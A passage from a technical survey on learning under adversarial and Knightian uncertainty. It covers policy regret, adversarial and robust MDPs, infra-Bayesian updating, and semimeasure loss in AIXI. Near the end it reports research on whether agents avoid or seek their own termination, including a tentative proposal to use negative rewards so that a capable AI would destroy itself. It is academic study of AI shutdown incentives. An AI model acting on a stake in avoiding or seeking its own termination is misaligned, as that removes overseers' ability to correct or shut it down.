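If the adversary remembers only the last m actions, the agent can recover, because its earlier actions stop affecting its rewards after m rounds. Arora and colleagues use this limit on memory to turn ordinary bandit algorithms into algorithms with low policy regret. The agent divides the game into batches of τ rounds, with τ larger than m. It plays one action throughout each batch and gives the algorithm only the batch's average reward, as if the batch were a single round.

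Tit-for-tat has m = 1, so a batch of 10 rounds is long enough to include its reaction. Ten defections in a row give a total reward of at most 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, while ten cooperations give at least 0 + 9 × 0.6 = 5.4, so the algorithm can now learn that cooperating is better.

If the original algorithm has a regret of at most R(J) after J rounds, the policy regret of the batched version is at most

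τ · R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The first term is the regret of the original algorithm multiplied by the length of a batch. The second covers the first m rounds of each batch, when the adversary is still reacting to the previous batch, and the third covers an incomplete batch at the end. For EXP3 against tit-for-tat, with 10,000 rounds and τ = 10, the terms are about 985, 1,000 and 10. The agent can therefore expect at least 6,000 − 1,995 ≈ 4,000, compared with at most 2,930 for EXP3 without batches.

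With the best choice of τ, the policy regret grows like T^(2/3), compared with √T for ordinary regret. Arora and colleagues had no matching lower bound in 2012, so they couldn't tell whether another algorithm could do better. The agent doesn't need to know m, but the bound gets worse as m grows. Against a partner who never forgives a defection, no finite m is large enough, so the theorem doesn't apply.

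De Farias and Megiddo had already combined expert advice with reactive environments in 2006, but according to Arora and colleagues, they analysed their algorithms without using regret. They assumed that an agent can learn the true value of any constant action at any point in the game by repeating it for long enough. This assumption is reasonable against tit-for-tat, but it fails against the unforgiving partner, because an agent that has defected once can never again find out what constant cooperation is worth.

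Ryabko and Hutter describe this line of work, including papers by Poland and Hutter, as building a "master" agent that does nearly as well as the best expert in any environment. The master can't always do as well as that expert would have done alone from the first cycle. In Heaven and Hell, one of two constant experts always reaches heaven, but no master can know in advance which one to follow. Limiting the opponent's memory lets the agent recover from following the wrong expert, as the value-stability condition does.

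### Markov decision processes with adversarial rewards

In an intermediate case, the transition probabilities are fixed but an adversary chooses the rewards. The standard model is an MDP with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each, in which the adversary can change the reward for each state and action between episodes. Regret compares the agent's total reward with that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. Since each episode starts afresh, a mistake can lose the agent at most one episode's reward.

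Fixed transitions let the agent treat this as a larger version of the bandit problem. Each policy has an occupancy measure, which gives the probability of visiting each state and taking each action there. The expected reward of an episode is the sum of these probabilities, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. Because a policy has the same occupancy measure in every episode, the agent can add up its estimates of past rewards and look for the occupancy measure that would have done best.

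If the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, it has to learn them as it acts. By 2020, the best regret bound for this case was about HS√(AT), while the lower bound was H√(SAT). *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Adversarial MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (Li and Tsuchiya, 2026) closed this gap, apart from logarithmic factors, with an algorithm whose regret grows like H√(SAT).

EXP3 knows the probability of each action it takes, and divides the reward by it. In an MDP with unknown transitions, the agent would have to divide by the probability of reaching a state, which it doesn't know. Earlier algorithms used a cautious overestimate of this probability, and the resulting errors contributed a factor of √S to the regret. Li and Tsuchiya's algorithm avoids the division by spreading the effect of each observed reward over later episodes. It stops using a reward sooner if later episodes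 suggest that the agent reaches that state and action often. It also estimates how much reward it loses to errors in its transition probabilities, and takes that into account when it chooses a policy.

With 100 states, removing the factor of √S makes the bound ten times smaller, but only in the very long run. The full bound also has a term of about H²S³A² · max{SA, H²}, which doesn't grow with √T. For H = 10, S = 100 and A = 4, this term is 6.4 × 10¹¹, so the bound guarantees nothing until the agent has played tens of billions of episodes. The result settles how regret grows with T, but it doesn't show that an agent can learn quickly.

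### When the adversary also controls the transitions

If the adversary can change the transitions between episodes, a policy no longer has a single occupancy measure. Earlier algorithms estimated an average set of transition probabilities, and their regret bounds included a term for the total change. If the transitions change substantially in every episode, this term grows in proportion to T.

*Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best fixed policy may need memory, even though each episode is an MDP. Suppose a lamp is green or red in the first step of an episode and dark in the second. In the second step, the left button gives a reward if the lamp was green, and the right button does if it was red. A policy must therefore remember the colour to select the rewarded button reliably. In a five-episode example from the paper, the best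 policy without memory loses an average of 2/5 per episode, while the best policy with memory loses nothing.

Their algorithm doesn't try to learn the transitions. To estimate how another policy would have done, it takes the reward of a whole episode and multiplies it by

(probability of the agent's actions under the other policy) / (probability of the same actions under its own policy).

The environment contributes the same factor to the history's probability under both policies, so it cancels in the ratio. Only the policies' action probabilities remain, and the agent knows those. This applies EXP3's estimation method to whole episodes.

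The regret grows like √((SA)^H · T), where S is the number of states at each step. This is slower than T, so the average regret per episode tends to zero. But the bound also grows exponentially with the length of an episode. With two states and two actions, (SA)^H is about a million for 10 steps and about a trillion for 20. Wang and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth.

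*Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026) gives a simple example of why learning is so slow. Each episode is like a combination lock with H digits, where one secret sequence of actions has a slightly better chance of a reward than all the others. The agent starts in a "good" state, and a single wrong action moves it to a "bad" state for the rest of the episode. But the adversary swaps the names of the two states at random at every step, so the agent can't tell which one it is in and learns only whether the whole sequence led to a reward. With A actions available at each step, this makes the problem a bandit with A^H arms, or about a billion for two actions and 30 steps.

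The difficulty disappears if the agent can see the transitions after each episode. Schlisselberg and colleagues work out the regret for each kind of feedback, using the best policy *without* memory as the benchmark. The last column leaves out constants and takes S = 10, A = 2 and H = 40:

| What the agent sees after an episode | Regret | Example |
|---|---|---|
| All rewards and all transitions | √(H³ST ln A) | 670√T |
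| Only its own rewards, but all transitions | Between √(H³SAT) and √(H³S²AT ln A) | Between 1,130√T and 2,980√T |
| All rewards, but only its own path | At least √(A^(H−1) · ST) | At least 2.3 million √T |
| Only its own rewards and path | √(A^H · ST) | 3.3 million √T |

In the first row, regret falls below 1 per episode after about 440,000 episodes. In the last, it takes about 11 trillion.

Even with full feedback, achieving low regret may be computationally infeasible. *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues, 2013) showed that an efficient algorithm with low regret would also solve the problem of learning parity with noise. In that problem, a learner sees labelled strings of n bits. Most labels indicate whether the number of ones in a hidden set of positions is odd or even, but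 some are wrong. The fastest known method takes time 2^(O(n/log n)), and cryptographers have built protocols on the assumption that the problem is hard.

The algorithms behind the table have this weakness because they keep a weight for every policy without memory, and the example has 2^400 of those. Efficient algorithms exist for some easier cases, such as finding the shortest path through a changing network. Earlier researchers found one for random connections and adversarial costs, and Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues found one for adversarial connections and random costs. Their method is still efficient when both are adversarial if the adversary has only a small number of networks to choose from.

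### Limiting the adversary or the benchmark

All these results for episodes rely on a fresh start. In a single unbroken run, the agent needs some other protection from its past mistakes. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues assume that the environment mixes quickly: whatever policy the agent follows, the difference between any two distributions over states shrinks by a factor of at least e^(−1/τ) per round. Their agent changes its policy only rarely, since each change takes time to have its full effect. If it sees the transitions and losses after each round, its regret relative to the best of N policies is at most

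(4 + 2τ²) · √(T ln N) + ln N.

For 1,000 policies and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 3,160 if τ = 2. If τ = 5, it is about 14,200, which is more than the agent could lose. The assumption also rules out every deterministic environment.

Schlisselberg and colleagues instead let the adversary control the transitions only at Λ fixed steps of each episode, such as when data passes through one vulnerable router in a network. The regret is then exponential in Λ but not in H, the number of steps in an episode, so if Λ is 2, the problem can still be manageable when episodes are long. The agent doesn't have to know which steps are vulnerable, but if it doesn't, its regret includes a term that grows like T^(2/3).

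Other researchers don't restrict the adversary but lower the benchmark again. They compare the agent's reward with the minimax value of the game instead of the reward of the best fixed policy in hindsight, much as Kosoy and Pathak measure regret against a guaranteed worst-case value.

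## What happens when an agent prepares for the worst environment in a set?

Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, and a risky action gives 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The agent knows only that p lies between 0.3 and 0.8. A maximin agent takes the safe action because 0.5 is more than the risky action's lowest possible expected reward, 0.3. An agent with a uniform prior over p takes the risky action because it expects a reward of 0.55. On average, the maximin agent gets 0.3 less per round than the other agent if p is 0.8, and 0.2 more if p is 0.3.

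The possible distributions of the risky action's reward form a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions that is closed (it contains its own limits) and convex (it contains every mixture of its members). The name comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi, who used such sets to represent beliefs. Uncertainty of this kind, where the agent has no good grounds for a prior, is often called Knightian. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived the maximin rule for such sets from axioms about preferences.

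An agent without a prior could also minimise its largest regret. Here it would take the risky action 60% of the time, which limits its expected regret to 0.12 whether p is 0.3 or 0.8. But its worst-case reward would fall from 0.5 to 0.38.

### Robust Markov decision processes

The Bellman equation requires exact transition probabilities. In practice people estimate them from data, and small errors can change the best policy a lot. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) and *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui) therefore replace each distribution with a set of distributions. Satia and Lave had studied such problems in 1973.

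For each state s and action a, let P(s, a) be the set of possible distributions of the next state and reward. The agent looks for the policy with the highest worst-case value, which it can find by adding a minimum to the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of min over ν in P(s, a) of Σ over s′, r of ν(s′, r | s, a) · [r + γ V(s′)].

For each action, the agent finds the lowest possible total of the immediate reward and the worst-case value of the next state. It then takes the action for which this total is highest.

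On the earlier machine, the agent can press left in the dark for a steady 0.2, or press right for a 1/2 chance of lighting the lamp and then collecting 1. With γ = 0.9, pressing right was the better choice, worth 3.10 from a dark lamp. If the agent knows only that the probability of lighting the lamp is between 0.2 and 0.8, the worst case is always 0.2, because a lit lamp is worth more than a dark one. Pressing right is then worth only 1.53, while pressing left forever is worth 2, so the robust agent never lights the lamp. If the probability is actually 1/2, it gives up 1.10. With a narrower range of 0.3 to 0.7, pressing right is worth 2.13 in the worst case, so the robust agent presses right.

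To solve the equation, we can start from any guess at V and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, as in an ordinary MDP, so with γ = 0.9 the error falls below 1% of its original size after 44 passes. The extra work is finding the minimum. Nilim and El Ghaoui describe sets for which this can be done "at practically no extra computing cost". But in Iyengar's tests, robust value iteration took about twice as long as the ordinary kind with 500 states, and nearly five times as long with 2,000.

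The sets can come from the same data as the estimates. Suppose the risky action has paid 55 times in 100 trials. A 95% confidence region for p runs from about 0.45 to 0.65, so a maximin agent still prefers the safe 0.5. After 5,500 successes in 10,000 trials, the region runs from about 0.54 to 0.56, and the agent takes the risky action. Grand-Clément (2026) notes in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that if the set contains the true probabilities with a given confidence, the robust policy achieves its worst-case value with at least that confidence.

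Iyengar simulated problems in which the agent must decide when to stop a random process. With 95% confidence sets, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the ordinary one when the estimated probabilities were exactly right, but its worst-case value was more than 2.5 times as high. Iyengar suggests that this is because the two policies differ in only a few critical states, and caution in those states is enough to raise the worst-case value substantially.

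### Rectangularity

The robust Bellman equation takes a separate minimum for each state and action. This is correct only if nature, the usual name for the imagined opponent, can make each choice without limiting its other choices. A set that allows this is called rectangular, because the possible combinations of choices form a product, as a rectangle is the product of two intervals.

Suppose a bet pays 1 if a first trial succeeds and a second one fails, and each trial succeeds with a probability between 0.3 and 0.8. If both trials must have the same success probability p, the bet pays with probability p(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.8, where it is 0.16. If the probability can differ between trials, the worst case is 0.3 in the first and 0.8 in the second, and the bet pays with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. A maximin agent choosing between the bet and a sure 0.1 should take the bet in the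 first case and refuse it in the second.

Nature benefits from choosing p again here because the two trials are different states of the bet, and a low p in one and a high p in the other is worst for the agent. Iyengar proved that if the agent always acts the same way in the same state, nature gains nothing by changing its choice when the process returns to that state.

An agent can sometimes gain by learning if the environment is chosen once and then stays fixed. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the first action leads to a good state with probability p and the second does so with probability 1 − p. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives 0, and both lead back to the start. If p is either 0 or 1 and γ = 0.9, an agent that chooses by coin toss on every visit to the start has an expected discounted reward of 2.37. An agent that tosses a coin only on the first visit learns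 which action works and can expect 4.29. But if p could also be 1/2, the two actions might be equally good, leaving nothing to learn, and no policy could guarantee more than 2.37. Making the set convex by adding every value of p between 0 and 1 therefore nearly halves the reward the agent can be guaranteed.

Two common kinds of rectangularity differ in whether nature can respond to the agent's action. In Iyengar's model, nature picks a distribution for each state and action separately, so it can respond to the action, and a deterministic policy is enough. In the example above, nature could make both actions lead to the bad state, and the agent would get nothing. Grand-Clément also treats the weaker *s-rectangular* case, where nature must choose one p for all the actions in a state. This is like a game with simultaneous moves, so the agent may need to randomise.

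Without rectangularity, even computing the worst-case value of one fixed policy can be infeasible. Grand-Clément proves this with a traveller who moves between cities and gets a reward only at home. Nature sets the probability of taking each road, but the probabilities of arriving in each city must also add up to 1, which ties the choices in different cities together. In the worst case, the traveller comes home as rarely as possible. If the roads allow a tour that visits every city exactly once before returning, that tour is the worst case. Computing the worst-case value would therefore show whether such a tour exists. Deciding this is NP-hard, which roughly means that no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in its size.

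If the set is rectangular, finding the worst case for a fixed policy means solving another MDP, in which nature is the agent and its actions are distributions. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that non-rectangular problems, by contrast, have no Bellman equation that shrinks errors each time it is applied.

Rectangularity is convenient but can be unrealistic. Iyengar compares road and data networks with uncertain delays. A driver may take so long to return to a junction that traffic has changed, so it is reasonable to let nature choose the delays again. A data network works much faster, so its delays may stay the same from one visit to the next. Nilim and El Ghaoui estimate their sets assuming that the probabilities are fixed, but then let nature vary them because the fixed-probability problem seems too hard to solve. This gives a safe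 but pessimistic bound. They show that, with discounting, the gap between the two problems shrinks to zero as the horizon grows.

### Plans that change after an observation

When a set is not rectangular, a maximin agent may also abandon its own plan. Iyengar discusses an example from the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider in which an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 balls that are blue or green in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball and at first announces only whether it is green.

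Suppose the agent wins 1 if the ball is green. If it isn't, the agent must bet on red or blue, and wins 1 if the bet is right.

| Bet if the ball is not green | Guaranteed chance of winning before the announcement | Guaranteed chance after hearing "not green" |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Blue | 2/3 | 0 |

Before the announcement, planning to bet on blue is better. This plan guarantees a 2/3 chance of winning, because the agent would win on either blue or green, and exactly 60 of the 90 balls are blue or green. Planning to bet on red guarantees only 1/3, because there may be no green balls. When the agent hears "not green", it updates every possible distribution by Bayes' rule. A bet on blue now guarantees nothing, because there may be no blue balls, while a bet on red still guarantees 1/3, so the agent switches to red. If it always switches, its guaranteed chance of winning falls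 from 2/3 to 1/3, although it never received any surprising information.

One remedy is to make the set rectangular by letting nature choose the urn's contents again after the announcement. The agent then plans from the start to bet on red and sticks to that plan. Shapiro (2014) likewise treats rectangularity as the property that lets a worst-case problem split into stages. But the guarantee is still only 1/3, and the enlarged set makes little sense as a description of an urn. Iyengar calls it "a very counterintuitive prior indeed". It allows the probability of drawing red to be anything from 1/9 to 1, even though exactly a third of the balls are red.

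Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel set out in 2020, keeps the original set and changes the way the agent updates. As Aryal and colleagues explain, each distribution in the set carries a weight and an offset. The agent values an action under that distribution as

weight × expected reward + offset,

and then takes the minimum over the set. When an observation rules out some outcomes, Bayes' rule would discard them and scale up the probabilities of the rest. The infra-Bayesian agent instead leaves the remaining probabilities as they are and adds to the offset the reward it would have expected from the outcomes that did not happen.

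In the urn, let b be the share of blue balls, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3. The share of green balls is 2/3 − b, and this becomes the offset when the agent hears "not green". The two bets are now worth

- red: 1/3 + (2/3 − b) = 1 − b, which is 1/3 in the worst case
- blue: b + (2/3 − b) = 2/3, whatever b is.

The agent therefore bets on blue, as planned. In general, a final step rescales the values so that a guaranteed reward of 0 has value 0 and a guaranteed reward of 1 has value 1, but this doesn't change the ranking of the actions. If the set contains only one distribution, the offset is the same for every action, and the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

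The agent keeps its guarantee of 2/3, but some people will find its bet odd. It knows that the ball isn't green, and it bets on blue even though there may be no blue balls. If there are none, then 60 of the balls are green, and the agent was likely to win without having to bet. The rule makes sense if the agent cares about how its plan does over all possible draws, but much less sense if it cares only about the current draw.

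### Learning when each hypothesis leaves something open

In a robust MDP, the agent knows the sets from the start. In a robust bandit, it has to learn them. Each hypothesis h assigns a credal set h(x) to every action x. One hypothesis h* is true, and the agent doesn't know which. In each round:

1. The agent chooses an action x.
2. An adversary picks any distribution from h*(x).
3. The agent sees an outcome drawn from that distribution and receives the reward that goes with it.

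A hypothesis of this kind can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe its own movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but people may react to it in ways that are hard to predict. A true hypothesis only has to be right about what it specifies, so assuming that the class contains one is much weaker than assuming that it contains the exact environment.

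Let V* be the highest expected reward that a single action guarantees under h*. The regret over T rounds is

T · V* − E[r_1 + … + r_T].

The benchmark, V*, is the reward an agent could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis but not the adversary's choices. In the opening example, V* is 0.5. If the true hypothesis put p between 0.6 and 0.8, V* would be 0.6, and an agent that always played safe would have a regret of 0.1 per round. Appel and Kosoy chose this benchmark partly because comparing the agent with the best policy in hindsight can lead to the same exponential regret in robust MDPs as in the adversarial MDPs of the previous section.

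Appel and Kosoy's algorithm has two parts. The first predicts the outcome of each action using an imaginary betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who bets against the market whenever the market's prediction lies outside the credal set for that hypothesis. The algorithm sets the predictions so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. The bettor for the true hypothesis would tend to profit from bad predictions, but can't have more than the total wealth, so the predictions can't be bad for long. With a million hypotheses, a standard measure of the total error stays below about 19 with 99% probability, however many rounds there are.

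Predictions that are accurate in this sense can still be too optimistic. Suppose the true hypothesis guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 for an action, the actual reward is 0.8, and the market keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction stays in the credal set, so the first kind of bettor has nothing to correct. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimist, who always bets that rewards will be lower than predicted.

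The second part chooses how to act on the predictions. For each way of randomising between actions, it finds the hypotheses that would be hard to tell apart from the current predictions and calculates how much regret the agent might have if one of them were true. It then picks the randomisation that makes this regret smallest. An action is then either good under all the plausible hypotheses or informative about which of them is true. Appel and Kosoy use a measure of this trade-off to characterise when the agent can learn at a useful rate. If this measure shrinks like some power of the allowed prediction error, and the prediction errors grow slowly enough, then regret grows like T raised to a power below 1. If the measure shrinks more slowly than every power, no algorithm can achieve that rate of regret.

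The theory gives regret bounds for two kinds of problem. In robust linear bandits, where linear equations connect the hypotheses to the possible outcomes, the bound over T rounds grows like √T and in proportion to the number of dimensions of the hypothesis class, while an earlier bound by Kosoy grew with the square of that number. In robust MDPs with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps, the regret is at most about H√(S³AT), while the best earlier bound grew like T^(2/3). With ten states and two actions, the new bound becomes smaller than the earlier one after about 20 million episodes, if we ignore constants and put rewards on the same scale.

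Neither result comes with an efficient algorithm, but Kosoy and Pathak give one for a special case of the linear problem. In this case, actions are points in one ball and outcomes are points in another, the reward is a linear function of both, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy. For example, a hypothesis might fix the sum of two quantities for each action, while the adversary chooses how to divide it.

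Their first algorithm keeps a region of combinations of actions and average outcomes that it considers possible. The region starts out small, so the adversary seems to have few options and most actions look better than they are. The agent picks the action with the best worst case according to this region and repeats it for a block of n rounds. If the average outcome falls inside the region, the agent received about as much as it expected, and its regret for the block is at most about √n. If the average falls outside, the regret can be as large as n, but the agent enlarges the region to include it. Each enlargement increases the region's volume by at least a constant factor, so there can be only about log n of them. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the total regret is at most about

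n + T/√n.

With n = T^(2/3), both terms are T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, the agent would use blocks of 10,000 rounds, and each term would be 10,000. The agent may never find out everything the adversary could do, but options the adversary never uses do no harm.

The second algorithm ends a block as soon as the evidence against the current region is strong enough, instead of waiting for n rounds. This reduces the regret to about √T, or 1,000 over a million rounds. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found this improvement from Kosoy and Pathak's notes. No algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case and have a lower bound of √T. Both algorithms run in polynomial time.

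Small changes make the problem NP-hard. This happens if the outcomes form a simplex (the set of all probability distributions over a finite list) instead of a ball, if the actions form a general polytope, or if the equations are slightly more complicated. In all three cases, finding the best action is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem where that step is easy but learning is still hard. If there are only finitely many actions, EXP3 solves the problem efficiently.

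### Tests of an infra-Bayesian agent

Aryal and colleagues built the first working reinforcement learning agent of this kind, for problems without states. The agent stores only the corners of its set of weighted distributions, because the minimum is always at a corner. Given a single distribution, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent on four two-armed bandits, as the theory requires.

In one test of Knightian uncertainty, the first arm pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities can change arbitrarily every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees 0.4 per round instead of 0.3. Its regret is at most 0.3 per round, when the arms pay 0.7 and 0.4. A Bayesian agent whose prior favours the first arm can have a regret of 0.5 per round, when the arms pay 0.3 and 0.8.

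This comparison depends on the choice of prior. The Bayesian agents in the test were certain of one corner of the possible range, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm. The test still illustrates that the infra-Bayesian agent can use the ranges without anyone having to turn them into a prior.

Their version of Newcomb's problem has $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. If the agent takes only the opaque box with probability p, a predictor of accuracy α fills that box with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The policy is therefore worth

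10 · [p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p).

This increases with p if 10(2α − 1) exceeds 1, that is, if the predictor's accuracy α is above 0.55. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent took one box above that accuracy and both boxes below it. With a perfect predictor, taking one box earns the agent $10, while taking both earns $1.

The agent succeeded here because it compared whole policies and knew how the predictor would respond to each, not because it was pessimistic. It knew all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and no set of environments to take a minimum over. Any agent that compared policies with the same knowledge would choose the same way.

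In the third and most informative experiment, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, the better arm also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm is better, but Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents in the table have a prior for both questions and choose greedily.

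| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The Bayesian agent does as well as the infra-Bayesian one in risky worlds and far better in safe ones if its prior is accurate, but it does disastrously if its prior is badly wrong. Thompson sampling hardly helped, with a catastrophe rate of 64.5%. In the mostly safe worlds, the worse arm gives 0.4 less reward per pull, so the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret of 39.6 means that it typically pulled that arm 99 times. The agent had correctly worked out which arm gave a reward more often and avoided that arm for this reason.

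These tests are very small. Every problem has two actions and no states, and the agent knows the structure of each problem in advance. A catastrophe here is a single large loss, after which the agent can carry on as before, unlike the traps in earlier sections. Infra-Bayesian updating is attractive mainly because it keeps plans consistent over several steps, but Aryal and colleagues leave multi-step problems for future work. They also note that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to time.

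### The cost of pessimism

One objection to maximin is that it ignores everything except the worst case. If the risky action gave a reward between 0.49 and 1, a maximin agent would still choose the safe 0.5, giving up a possible gain of 0.5 to avoid a possible loss of 0.01. It would do this even if almost all its evidence suggested that p was near the upper end of the range.

The answer also depends heavily on where the set ends. If we raise the lower limit from 0.49 to 0.51, the agent switches to the risky action, however implausible the values in between are. Nilim and El Ghaoui warn that giving each transition probability its own interval can represent statistical uncertainty very poorly and lead to very conservative policies. They therefore prefer likelihood regions, which are based on how well a whole distribution fits the data.

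A maximin agent may also never gather the evidence that would make it less cautious. In the opening example, it could try the risky action a few times to see how often that action is rewarded. But in the worst case p is 0.3, so each try loses 0.2 and reveals nothing useful. The agent therefore always takes the safe action, even if p is 0.8.

Appel and Kosoy reply that an agent with low regret on every hypothesis in its class will also exploit environments that aren't adversarial. Several hypotheses can be true at once. If p, the risky action's probability of reward, is 0.8 in every round, then "p is always 0.8" and "p can be anything from 0.3 to 0.8 in each round" are both true. The first guarantees an average reward of 0.8 and the second only 0.5. An agent with low regret on both must average close to 0.8, so it has to try the risky action. If an adversary keeps changing p, only the second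 hypothesis is true, and the agent has to average close to 0.5.

With two actions, EXP3 achieves this. Its expected regret over 10,000 rounds is at most about 309, so it averages at least 0.77 if p is always 0.8, and at least 0.47 whatever the adversary does. Its guarantee is at most 0.03 per round below the maximin agent's, but it can recover nearly all of the 0.3 per round that the maximin agent would lose by being cautious.

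This reply works only if the class contains the more precise hypothesis. An agent that considers only the wide range has no regret when it averages 0.5, even if 0.8 was available. The agent also needs enough rounds to learn from and has to survive its experiments. If it makes the choice only once, or if a single failure of the risky action would leave it in a trap, it can't learn p without risking an unacceptable loss, and has to choose between taking the guaranteed 0.5 and relying on a prior it has no good reason to trust.

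## What does a universal agent assume where its model leaves the future undefined?

A robust agent represents its uncertainty explicitly, as a set of distributions. AIXI's uncertainty is harder to see because it uses a single distribution, the mixture ξ. The probabilities in ξ add up to less than 1, and AIXI has no prediction for the missing part. It still has to give that part a value, and that value is an assumption about how good or bad the unknown will be.

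### Why some of the probability is missing

AIXI's mixture gives weight to programs that read actions and print percepts. Some of these programs stop printing. A program may halt after its thousandth percept, or get stuck in a calculation that never ends. Its weight then supports no next percept, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts add up to less than 1. The shortfall is the semimeasure loss:

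L(h_t a_t) = 1 − Σ over e_t of ν(e_t | h_t a_t).

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* stresses that the value a semimeasure gives to a string x is the probability that the sequence begins with x, not that it is exactly x. Suppose a sequence begins with x with probability 0.5, and begins with x followed by another symbol with probability 0.45. The remaining 0.05 is the probability that the sequence ends at x, so the semimeasure loss after x is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1.

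No algorithm can identify all the programs that stop, so we can't just leave them out, though that would be simpler. A program that has printed nothing for a year may print its next percept tomorrow. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) consider a version of the mixture for predicting sequences that counts only programs that print forever. This version isn't limit-computable, which means no program can produce approximations that converge to it. We can approximate the ordinary mixture by running more and more programs for longer and longer, and adding a program's weight whenever its output appears.

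*Solomonoff induction* (2026) explains that allowing semimeasures also makes universality possible, because the class of semimeasures that a program can approximate from below contains universal members. A universal member gives every event at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other member gives it. The mixture over the class is itself in the class. No computable probability distribution is universal among the computable distributions, for much the same reason that every computable predictor in the guessing game has a computable opponent that always beats it.

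### Rewards before the end

Hutter's original formula for an infinite lifetime adds up the rewards of the first m cycles, weights each total by the probability of the whole m-cycle history, and lets m grow. Leike and Hutter point out that a history that ends adds nothing to the value under this formula, however much reward came before the end. In their example, one action gives a reward of 1 and the environment ends. The other gives a tiny reward, say 0.01, and the environment continues forever with no further reward. The formula gives the first action a value of 0, so the agent chooses the second.

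They therefore recommend weighting each reward by the probability of getting as far as that reward:

V(π, ν) = Σ over t of γ_t · Σ over histories of t cycles of r_t · P(history),

where γ_t is the discount for cycle t. This is the recursive value. It prefers the action that pays 1, and it makes a nearly optimal AIXI with an infinite lifetime limit-computable. Under the old formula, this fails for some choices of universal computer.

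The recursive value adds nothing for cycles that never happen, which is the same as giving them a reward of 0. Whether that is pessimistic or optimistic depends on the other rewards.

### Missing probability as death

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. A policy chooses an action after each percept, so if no percept arrives, the agent never acts again. They prove that in any environment with missing probability, assigning that probability to a permanent state with reward 0 leaves the value of every policy unchanged.

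Suppose an agent has one cycle left and two buttons. Left pays 0.75 for certain. Right pays 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.4 with probability 0.3, and the remaining 0.1 is missing. If rewards run from 0 to 1, pressing right is worth

0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.72,

so the agent presses left. Now subtract 1 from every reward, so that they run from −1 to 0. Left is worth −0.25, and right is worth

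0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × (−0.6) + 0.1 × 0 = −0.18,

so the agent presses right. Adding a constant to all rewards normally leaves the best policy unchanged. Here it doesn't, because the value of the missing part stays at 0 when everything else moves. An ending is the worst possible outcome on the first scale and the best possible outcome on the second.

Martin and colleagues prove this for agents that know their environment. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain death, as long as some other action has a positive value. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action as soon as one is available. They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device, so that an AI system would destroy itself once it became capable enough. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous.

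An agent that has to learn its environment misjudges the danger. Suppose it gives equal weight to two environments that produce the same percepts, except that one has a 10% chance of ending in each cycle and the other never ends. Each cycle the agent survives is evidence for the safe environment. After 50 cycles, the dangerous one has a weight of only about 0.5%, so the agent puts its risk of dying in the next cycle at about 0.05%. If it is in the dangerous environment, the risk is still 10%. The agent can't correct this mistake because the only event that would reveal it is the agent's own death, after which it can't learn.

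Martin and colleagues show that if the true environment is computable, AIXI's estimate of its chance of death tends to 0 along its actual history, whatever the true risk. The estimate need not fall for actions the agent avoids. An agent that never jumps off a cliff gets no evidence about what jumping would do, and can keep believing that it would be fatal.

### Missing probability as ignorance

A program that stops printing makes no further predictions, but this need not mean that the agent has died. Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a note on their paper, Wyeth calls interpreting it as death insufficiently justified. A program can also stop at an easily specified point, such as the millionth cycle, even if nothing special happens to the agent then.

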